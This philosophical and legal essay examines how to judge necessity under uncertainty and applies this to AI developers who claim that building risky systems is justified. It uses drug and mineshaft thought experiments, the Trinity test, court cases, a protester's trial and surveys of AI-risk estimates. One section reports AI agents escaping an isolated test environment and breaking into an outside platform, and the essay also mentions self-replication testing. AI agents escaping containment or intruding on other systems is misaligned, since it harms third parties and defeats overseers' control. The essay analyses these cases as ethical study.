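In the cases so far, the full facts would have shown that another act was better than the one the agent chose. Frank Jackson described a case in 1991 in which the agent is certain of this beforehand and still seems to choose correctly. Jill, a doctor (not the Jill who shot Earl), is treating a patient, John, for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

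Jill should obviously give him drug A. If, for illustration, a complete cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −10,000, and drug A is certain to bring relief, then drug A has an expected value of 90. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950. Yet Jill knows that A is not the best drug on the facts, because one of the other two would cure John completely.

In Parfit's mineshaft case, as Kiesewetter retells it, 100 miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, floodwater is rising, and the rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. They can flood either shaft or both. If they flood only one, they have a 50 percent chance of saving all 100 miners, and otherwise they kill them all. If they flood both, exactly 90 survive. Flooding one shaft saves 50 miners on average, so the rescuers should flood both.

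That choice kills ten people. Those deaths are unnecessary on the facts, because flooding the empty shaft would have saved everybody, and the rescuers know this when they act. A judge who goes by the evidence can call the deaths necessary, because every option that might have avoided them carried a far greater risk.

The mineshaft case also shows a fault in Parfit's definition of evidence-relative wrongness. He asks whether an act would be wrong if what the evidence supports were true. This test works when somebody has a false belief. In one of his examples, a person wrongly thinks that running from a poisonous snake will save her life, when she can survive only by standing still. If her belief were true, she ought to run, so she ought to run in the belief-relative sense. But everything the rescuers believe about the shafts is already true, and flooding the empty shaft would still be best.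 Kiesewetter concludes that Parfit's test gives the wrong answer here. An evidence-relative standard has to weigh the possibilities by their probability, as Lazar does when he compares risks in his definition.

Michael Zimmerman used Jackson's case to argue against the fact-relative view in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008). A morally conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give drug A. But a conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong, and if the fact-relative view were true, Jill would know that giving drug A is wrong. Zimmerman concludes that the fact-relative view is false, and that people ought to choose the option with the best prospects given their evidence.

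One might answer that "ought" has two senses, and that Jill ought to give A in one sense and the curative drug in the other. Steinhoff, citing Zimmerman, objects that distinguishing these senses does not settle a moral question. Jill has only one decision to make, and she still needs to know which "ought" to follow.

Peter Graham defended the fact-relative view in a 2010 article, *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation*. He argues that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do wrong, because some wrongs are much worse than others and they care most about avoiding the worst ones. Giving John a drug that only relieves his condition is a small wrong. Giving him drug B might be no wrong at all, but it might also kill him. A conscientious doctor will therefore accept the small wrong to avoid risking the terrible one.

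Suppose the size of a wrong is the amount by which an act falls short of the best one available. Drug A falls short by 10 for certain. Drug B falls short by nothing if it is the cure and by 10,100 if it is the poison, or by 5,050 on average. An act's expected shortfall is the average value of the best act in each possible situation, minus the act's own expected value. The first figure is the same for every act, so the act with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected value. If wrongs are measured this way, Graham's conscientious doctor and Zimmerman's will always choose the same drug.

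So Graham can explain why Jill gives drug A. The remaining dispute is whether she wrongs John by doing so. Graham's answer seems strained, because when somebody breaks a minor promise to avoid a small risk of killing a stranger, most people would say that she did the right thing, not the lesser of two possible wrongs. But the case does not prove him mistaken, and his view has the advantage of explaining why the rescuers might feel that they owe something to the families of the ten miners. The fact-relative verdict plays no part in deciding what to do beforehand, though, since even Graham's conscientious person decides by comparing risks on the evidence.

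A company deciding whether to launch a powerful AI system may be in a similar position. Suppose that, on the company's evidence, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe and 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, and that two years of testing would show which. The values below are invented, and the value for the catastrophe is already weighted for harm to people who are not liable.

| | The system is safe | The system is dangerous | Expected value |
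|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch now** | 100 | −10,000 | −910 |
| **Delay and test** | 90 | −1 | 80.9 |
| **Abandon the system** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delay is never the best course on the facts. If the system is safe, people lose two years of its benefits, and if it is dangerous, the company would have done better to abandon it at once and save the cost of the tests. The company knows this but still ought to delay. With these values, it should delay whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.1 percent and about 99 percent, launch the system below that range, and abandon it above. A developer therefore cannot defeat the case for delay merely by showing that delay would probably prove wasteful.

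Judging by the evidence does not always favor caution. If the tests were unreliable, or if a less careful rival would launch in the meantime, the figures would change and the evidence could favor building, even though the developer knew that some other course would be better on the facts.

### Why objective chances do not settle the dispute

Someone who judges necessity by the facts might hope to reach the same verdicts by using objective chances, which are probabilities that exist whether or not anybody knows them. The defender who aims at his attacker's leg would then do what is necessary if leg shots have a lower chance of killing, even if this attacker dies.

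Lazar found that restating necessity in terms of risk does not help with the hidden button, and it does not help with the mineshafts either. The miners are already in one shaft or the other, so the objective chance that they are in shaft A is either zero or one. The 50 percent describes only what the rescuers know. A judge who used objective chances would tell them to flood the empty shaft, which is the advice they cannot follow. The same problem arises with Drug B, which is already either the cure or the poison.

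If an event is undetermined, as the decay of a radioactive atom may be, a fact-relative judge could use objective chances to condemn a reckless act that happened to do no harm. But she would first have to decide how to describe the act, which was Lazar's difficulty with the grenade. A shot to the leg is generally less dangerous than a shot to the head, but not if it is described as a shot to the exact spot where the bullet will sever an artery. Lazar admitted that he did not know how to choose between such descriptions without being arbitrary.

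A company releasing an AI system can also choose how to describe the release. It is releasing software, and almost no software releases have led to catastrophe. It may also be releasing the first system that can break into well-defended computer networks, and there is no record of how often that ends badly. Both descriptions are true, and a company that wants a low risk estimate will prefer the first. A judge who asks about evidence doesn't have to accept either description, because she can consider everything the company knew about the system and ask what estimate it supported.

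Steinhoff questions why anyone judging necessity by the facts would need probabilities, since an observer who knew everything would know what was going to happen. He is criticizing McMahan, who added probabilities to his account of necessity in 2018. McMahan also holds that soldiers on the just side of a war are not liable to attack, because their cause is justified on the facts. Steinhoff argues that these two positions conflict. If McMahan judges purely by the facts, he says, no real war is justified, and soldiers on both sides are equally liable. If McMahan lets probabilities decide, the justification no longer rests on the facts alone, and his own account says that only a justification on the facts protects soldiers from liability.

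McMahan could reply that probabilities are facts too. That would answer the charge of inconsistency, but it would not help the rescuers at the mine.

### The Trinity test

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced an uncertainty of this kind, about a risk to everyone on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

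Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in detail. They compared the energy fusion would add to a region of very hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were greater even on assumptions that favored ignition, so the reaction should die out. But they had little experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they could not rule out every more complicated way the burning might spread.

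Häggström quotes the end of their report, where they wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. He presents this as a doubt that the project's leaders left unresolved when they went ahead with the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. However, the report is dated 1946, so nobody could have read that sentence before the test. The sentence does suggest that its authors still saw gaps in the argument a year later.

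According to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that the calculations had left any such probability. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance would have meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Whether that was acceptable would have depended on what the test was needed for.

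The original reason for the Manhattan Project no longer held by the time of the bomb test in July 1945. The project began because scientists and officials feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this. Germany surrendered in May 1945.

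The United States was still at war with Japan, and officials hoped that a bomb would end that war sooner. This was a different claim of necessity, with different alternatives, and historians still dispute it. The risk of delay had also changed. Spending a few more months on calculations in 1943 might have given Germany a lead, while the same delay in July 1945 might have prolonged the war with Japan.

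Physicists now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere. It still did harm, since fallout drifted over people living nearby, but on the facts the risk of ignition was zero. That does not show that the physicists were justified in going ahead. If a second laboratory had exploded an identical bomb without asking whether the air would burn, its decision would have been outrageous, even though the atmosphere was never in danger. The real physicists did ask, and they had strong theoretical grounds for their answer, so on ignition alone their decision was probably reasonable. It is much less clear that they had a good enough reason to accept even a tiny remaining doubt once Germany had surrendered.

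People easily mistake a lucky result for a vindication. In *Unwitting Justification*, Westen (2018) imagines that Jack maliciously burns Jane's cornfield, not knowing that a forest fire is approaching. The burned field stops the fire from reaching the town. Westen thinks the town may punish Jack less because it is relieved. But he holds that Jack is as culpable as any successful arsonist, because Jack did everything he thought was needed to commit the crime.

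Häggström sees a parallel to Trinity in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company reported that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, said that understanding those risks needed further research, and released the model anyway. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, but judging whether the release was justified would require examining the tests that led OpenAI to say "probably" and what it would have lost by waiting for more tests.

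## Whose evidence counts, and how much must be gathered

A judge who examined the tests behind OpenAI's "probably" would soon have to decide what else to examine. The company's managers may have been more confident than the test reports allowed. Another month of testing might have changed the picture, and outside researchers may have known things that nobody at the company had heard. Since Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available, a developer's "evidence" could mean any of the following:

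- sincere belief, meaning what the people running the company actually thought;
- the company's files, meaning what a reasonable person would have concluded from them;
- reasonable inquiry, meaning what the company would have learned if it had looked as hard as it should have;
- pooled evidence, meaning what someone could have concluded from everything that developers, outside researchers and governments knew between them.

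Judging by sincere belief is the belief-relative standard. The others are all versions of the evidence-relative standard, and they can give different verdicts.

### A case in which the four readings disagree

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a supposedly isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a California suit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, alleges this delay. The complaint gives only the plaintiffs' side, but OpenAI's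 dates support this allegation.

In this example, whose details and figures are invented, a company is in a similar position on July 17. It wants to run its agents for another week because the results will help hospitals defend themselves against hackers. This benefit would justify the run only if the chance of an escape were below 5 percent.

| | What the evidence contains | Chance of an escape | Verdict |
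|---|---|---|---|
| **Sincere belief** | The managers trust the test environment | 1% | Run |
| **The company's files** | Unread alerts report unexplained outside connections | 10% | Do not run |
| **Reasonable inquiry** | A two-day check traces the alerts to a faulty monitor | 2% | Run |
| **Pooled evidence** | A hacked platform's records match the agents' activity | 60% | Do not run |

Each reading reverses the conclusion of the one before it, so gathering more evidence does not always support caution. A company could also exploit this by stopping its investigation once it liked the answer.

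The line between reasonable inquiry and pooled evidence depends on how easily the company could have asked. If the platform had announced the break-in the day before, a careful company would have sent an email asking about it, and that one email might have produced the matching records. But without an announcement, the company would have had no reason to ask, and the records would have been as useless to it as the hidden button was to Lazar's defender.

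### Sincere belief

In *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, Spelman (2017) argues that moral obligations depend on what the agent believes. To argue that they do not depend on the facts, he imagines a doctor who believes, as her evidence suggests, that a drug will almost certainly cure her patient and cannot harm him. The drug kills him. Spelman argues that anyone who violates a moral obligation deserves punishment, and since the doctor doesn't deserve any, she did not violate one.

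The doctor's case does not support that further step, because her belief and her evidence agree. When the two differ, Spelman accepts some unwelcome results. One is that Hitler acted permissibly in ordering genocide if he believed that it was best. Another is that people with no beliefs about what is best have no moral obligations, so a manager could avoid obligations by never forming a view. Spelman softens this by allowing that an act can be permissible without being the morally best one. But a developer's belief that building is necessary cannot show that it is.

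W. K. Clifford describes a case closer to the developer's in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner knows his ship is old and may need repairs. He talks himself out of his doubts, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford grants that the owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, but holds him guilty because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him." He adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

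English criminal courts are more forgiving of unreasonable mistakes. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), a man called Mason saw a youth rob a woman and caught him. Williams, who had missed the robbery, saw Mason dragging the youth along the street and punched Mason to stop what he took for an assault. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that his mistake had to be reasonable. Lord Lane said that if a defendant really held a belief, its unreasonableness "is neither here nor there" in deciding guilt, although an unreasonable belief is harder to accept as sincere.

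This rule covers only the defendant's beliefs about the facts. The jury still decides whether his force would have been reasonable if those beliefs were true. A court that treated a developer the same way would accept a sincere estimate of a 3 percent pandemic risk, but would decide for itself whether that risk justified building the AI.

English judges apply a stricter rule to self-defense in civil cases than in criminal ones. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the family of an unarmed man sued after a police officer shot him dead in his bedroom. The House of Lords held that an officer who claims self-defense must show that his mistake was reasonable as well as honest. Criminal courts decide whether to punish someone, while civil courts also decide what people may do to each other. The civil rule is therefore the closer model for a developer who pleads necessity, because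 the developer claims to be entitled to expose other people to danger.

### Reasonable belief and careless appraisal

Even in criminal cases, New York requires a defendant's belief that force was necessary to be reasonable. In December 1984, Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a subway train after one of them told him to give them five dollars. The lower courts dismissed the main charges because the prosecutor had told the grand jury to consider how a reasonable man would have seen the situation. In *People v. Goetz* (1986), the state's highest court restored the charges. It said that acquitting people because their beliefs seemed reasonable to them "would allow citizens to set their own standards for the permissible use of force."

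The same objection applies to a company that would set its own standard for risking other people's lives. But the court still allowed jurors to consider the men's movements, everyone's size and Goetz's earlier experience of being robbed. A jury later acquitted him of attempted murder and convicted him only of possessing a gun illegally. Whether a belief is reasonable can therefore depend heavily on which circumstances the judge includes. For a developer, these should include its expertise, which makes the standard more demanding because a competent engineer may notice a warning in a test report that an ordinary reader would miss.

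Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, the necessity defense depends partly on how carefully a person judged whether his conduct was necessary. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person "believes to be necessary" to avoid a greater harm, but it does not let him decide which harm is greater. Under section 3.02(2), he loses the defense to some charges if he was "reckless or negligent" in "appraising the necessity for his conduct". Suppose a man sincerely but negligently believes that he can save a crowd only by diverting a runaway truck into a cottage, and he kills someone inside. He keeps his defense to murder but loses it for negligent homicide, which requires only negligence. If he knew he might be wrong and recklessly ignored this, he also loses his defense to manslaughter.

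Under the Code, therefore, a sincere belief limits how serious a crime someone can be guilty of, but whether they escape conviction altogether depends on how well they appraised the necessity of acting. The same subsection covers recklessness or negligence in "bringing about the situation", which would matter to a developer that had helped start the race it cites as justification.

### How international courts judge uncertain danger

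A government that breaks a treaty may also plead necessity. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, allows this only if breaking the obligation is "the only way" to protect "an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead necessity.

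The International Court of Justice had applied an earlier draft of this rule in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, saying that the dams threatened wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. The court held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. It accepted that a peril need not have caused damage yet, but said that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril' could not suffice". Scientific uncertainty about the dams' effects, however serious, did not establish a peril by itself. The court also found that Hungary had other ways to respond, such as treating the water.

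This does not rule out every distant or uncertain danger. The court said a peril far in the future could count as imminent if it was already certain to come. The International Law Commission's commentary goes a little further, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the peril is "clearly established on the basis of the evidence reasonably available at the time". That wording is close to reasonable inquiry. It also suggests a way to treat probabilities, since strong evidence could establish a 3 percent chance of a pandemic even though nobody knows whether one will come. The judges in 1997 did not say whether a well-established but small chance would be enough, and their language about certainty suggests it might not be.

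Governments also disagree about which scientists to believe. In the *EC–Hormones* case (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules required the Europeans to base the ban on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body said that responsible governments usually follow mainstream scientific opinion, but may in good faith rely on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". It was more willing to accept this when a risk was "life-threatening in character".

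The Europeans still lost. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that hormone-treated meat would give breast cancer to about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body found that his estimate did not come from studies of the residues in such meat and could not outweigh the studies that found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The other studies the Europeans cited were too general. So a minority opinion can be enough, but only if it rests on research on the specific danger.

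A developer could not easily use this ruling to defend relying on a minority of experts who think AI is safe, because the Europeans relied on a minority's warning to keep a product away from their own people, not on its reassurance to expose others to one. The developer would have a stronger case if it cited a minority warning about pandemics, but it would then need studies showing how its system would reduce that risk. General optimism about AI and medicine would be too general, as the studies of hormones were.

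The trade rules also allow governments to take provisional measures when science cannot yet support a proper assessment, but governments that do so must "seek to obtain the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of risk".

### When ignorance is culpable

"Culpable Ignorance" (1983), by the philosopher Holly Smith, describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor means well and does not know the danger, but would have known it after reading the latest issue of a medical journal. Smith separates the failure to read the journal from the harmful treatment that followed. If the failure was culpable, the question is whether it makes the doctor culpable for the treatment too.

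Philosophers disagree about the answer. Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. That would excuse many careless people, since few of them decide to be careless. But even if Rosen is right about blame, the doctor's treatment may still have been unjustified, because the journal was on the desk and the doctor had a duty to know what was in it.

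In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court considered how far such a duty reaches. Two tugboats had lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Weather reports would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working radios, and most tug owners did not supply any. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

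In *The T.J. Hooper*, the radios would have prevented the loss only by supplying information, so the owners were at fault for failing to find out. They also could not defend themselves by pointing to what other owners did. Likewise, if a test is cheap and the danger is large, an AI company cannot excuse skipping it by saying that its rivals skip it too. But the case concerned a known danger and a known way to learn about it. It is harder to say that a company should have run a test nobody had invented, although a company that builds a new kind of system may have a duty to help invent one.

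### When the cost of waiting ends the duty

Sometimes there is no time to gather more evidence. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Brown v. United States* (1921) that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." A defender in that position must act on what he can see. A company that plans a system for two years has more time to investigate, though it may face a deadline that makes further tests impractical.

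The duty to gather evidence ends when the burden of another round of inquiry would exceed its expected benefit. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm after release. If the fault is there, each month of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding it, and the company could then repair it at no cost. The system's benefits are large enough that releasing it is better than abandoning it.

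1. The first month has a 5 percent chance of finding the fault, so it saves 50 units of expected harm.
2. If the company finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3 percent. A second month then saves about 26 units.
3. If it again finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.7 percent, and a third month saves about 14 units.

If a month's delay does 20 units of harm, the company should test for two months and then release the system. If people are dying in a pandemic that the system could help to stop, and each month's delay does 60 units of harm, even the first month of testing does more harm than it prevents. In that case, the company may act on the evidence it has. It would not be to blame for what it still didn't know, although the system would still have a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

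With these figures, a developer could end its own duty to test too early, because it supplies the estimate of the harm from delay, and any estimate above 50 excuses it from testing. The claim that there is no time to inquire therefore needs its own evidence. The developer can often check that claim easily, by asking health officials how soon they could use the system or asking a rival whether it plans to launch in the spring. The judge should also ask when the time ran out. Like the man who destroyed his Taser, a developer that could have tested during the previous year but did not has created its own emergency.

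### Evidence that only one party holds

Developers know things about their systems that nobody else can check. If a company says its tests showed the danger was small, a judge who cannot see the tests cannot tell whether they supported that conclusion. Without access to the company's files, a judge trying to apply a reasonable person's standard ends up relying on the company's description of its own beliefs.

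A court faced this difficulty in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop to be valued, and the apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Nobody knew what the stones were worth, so the judge told jurors to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Someone assessing a developer's claims about AI could likewise assume that any test results they haven't seen are as bad for the developer as the known facts allow.

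That presumption would be unfair if the developer had a good reason for secrecy. A test report might explain how to make a weapon, or reveal a flaw that criminals could use before anyone fixed it. But the company can still show such results to a trusted examiner without publishing them, and outside evaluators exist partly for this purpose. A company that refuses to do even that can hardly complain if others discount its estimate.

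Governments also have private evidence, especially about rival countries and biological weapons. When an official tells a company that a foreign rival is close to building a dangerous system, the company may have seen none of the intelligence behind the claim. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb program. A colleague who had not heard this would still have had the fear of a German bomb as a reason to stay. Judged by the evidence the two men had between them, the original case for the project had disappeared, but the colleague could not have known that.

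Pooled evidence is therefore a poor test of what one company should have done, unless the company could have obtained it by asking. It is a better test for a government, which can order companies to disclose their results and consult its own intelligence agencies. The most defensible standard for a developer's own claim of necessity is what the developer could have learned through reasonable inquiry. Unlike a standard of sincere belief, this doesn't reward a company for leaving its alerts unread. It also doesn't require managers to know what nobody would have told them.

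### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

A protester in San Francisco tried to base a necessity defense on AI risk. On February 22, 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chains.

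KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that this happened on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Before chaining the door, one of Kaufmyn's co-defendants claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. Kaufmyn later said the group saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires a defendant to prove, as more likely than not, that:

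- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had "no adequate legal alternative";
- her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
- she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
- a reasonable person would have believed this too;
- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

California requires the belief to be both sincere and reasonable. Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence of her sincerity. Stuart Russell, an eminent computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defense on whether AI is dangerous. According to International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity*, he argued that developers should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before continuing to build more capable AI. AI's dangers were central to Kaufmyn's defense,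 but in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, where Russell also testified, the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by them, ABC News reports.

Russell's testimony could help show that the danger was real, but it could do much less to show that chaining a door was necessary. Kaufmyn herself estimated that the catastrophe could be as much as three years away, which makes it difficult to call that Saturday an emergency. She could also have kept protesting from the sidewalk. She might answer that a lawful protest would not have stopped OpenAI, but blocking the door of a closed office was unlikely to stop it either.

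In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count because of First Amendment issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. It also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

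It is less clear whether the jury was allowed to acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. The judge had not yet decided when the trial began. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* quotes her as saying "if we get the necessity defense" and reports that she expected a longer trial if she did. After the verdict, International Business Times UK reported that she had argued necessity and that the jury rejected the argument. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report, likewise says that jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. But the San Francisco District Attorney announced the convictions without mentioning necessity.

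Jurors may hear a defendant explain why she acted and still not be allowed to acquit her for that reason. A California judge gives the necessity instruction only if there is enough evidence for jurors to find every element. Russell's appearance and the two news reports suggest that jurors heard the argument, but they do not establish that Begert gave the instruction. Even if he did, a guilty verdict does not show which element the jury found unproven. The jury may have thought AI was extremely dangerous but convicted Kaufmyn because she could have moved to the sidewalk. The verdict therefore does not show that jurors found her estimate of AI risk unreasonable.

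### Whether a protester's estimate must count too

*Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, who called the trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman went to jail for nonviolent protest while AI executives who say their products may cause extinction did not. Kaufmyn needed a legal defense because she had broken the law, whereas building advanced AI is generally lawful, so no prosecutor asks a developer to prove necessity. But anyone judging the two morally has to ask both whether their actions were necessary, and the developer is imposing the far greater risk.

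If a developer's sincere belief that a rival would be worse is enough to justify building, then Kaufmyn's sincere belief that building will kill everyone must be enough to justify her actions too. Stop AI describes its methods as nonviolent, but this standard is dangerous because someone equally sincere could use the same estimate to justify violence.

A reasonable person's standard should also treat executives and protesters alike when they rely on the same evidence. Kaufmyn cited Sam Altman's statement that the worst outcome of AI development could be "lights out for all of us". Members of her group often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20 percent. A protester may use a high estimate of AI risk to argue that no company should build the technology if an executive may use the same estimate to argue that only a careful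 company should build it.

Accepting someone's estimate does not settle whether their act was necessary. Suppose the blockade lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives in expectation, which far outweighs the harm of padlocking an empty office. But if a lawful protest might have lowered the chance by just as much, the blockade would have been proportionate but unnecessary. Developers face the same problem, because almost any reduction in extinction risk, however tiny, looks worth a great deal.

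A developer might argue that its estimate deserves more weight because it has seen its own systems and test results. That is fair if it lets others examine them. Kaufmyn's lawyer subpoenaed Altman to give evidence about the dangers of AI, and a judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025, possibly for good legal reasons. But if a developer's estimate counted for more because of evidence nobody else could examine, the developer would gain authority by keeping its results secret.

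## The disputed estimates of AI risk and of the risks AI might reduce

People who can't see a developer's files can still consult other people's estimates of the risk. Researchers have asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters how likely a catastrophe is, and several heads of AI companies have offered their own estimates. These range from about one in ten thousand to near certainty. Much of the variation is due to people answering different questions, few of which are about how much the risk would change if a developer acted differently.

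### Current estimates of AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, they used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

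The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 percent for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. These are averages, and the specialists disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

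The 24 figures cannot be added together to get a total risk, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. If the catastrophes always happened together, it would be only the chance of the most likely one.

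The specialists may also be unusually worried. Some nominated themselves, each rated only risks within their own expertise, and none had to show a record of accurate forecasting. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026. In the survey, a catastrophe meant the death within five years of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of that period, which today would be over 800 million people.

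The panel estimated the risk under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. Assuming slow progress, with AI remaining a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work, the median estimates for the same years were 1, 5 and 10 percent. These medians do not show how widely the experts differed.

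Combining these figures into one forecast would require the probability of each scenario. The panel's early results seemed to give these probabilities, but readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, rather than how likely each scenario was. Someone could expect a quarter of the panel to choose rapid progress while thinking that rapid progress was very unlikely. The institute revised its report.

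An older and much larger survey, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The median estimate, which had no time limit, was 5 percent.

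AI Impacts also tested different wordings on separate groups. The median was 5 percent when it asked whether AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but 10 percent when it asked whether human inability to control AI would do so. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A difference of five percentage points can therefore reflect the wording or the choice of respondents.

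Heads of AI companies have been less precise. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who saw a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity. Sam Altman has said superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, without giving a number. None of the three gave a time frame. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt, so their selection is unlikely to include the most reassuring remarks.

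### How definitions change the numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel asked the same experts about smaller and larger AI disasters, and their estimates varied greatly with the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. That is at least 12 times the median estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date.

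Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, whose participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the main tournament, which brought together experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. The 21.5 percent figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of the tournament range. To explain the gap, Saeri and colleagues point to the different definitions of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths in the tournament and one million in their study.

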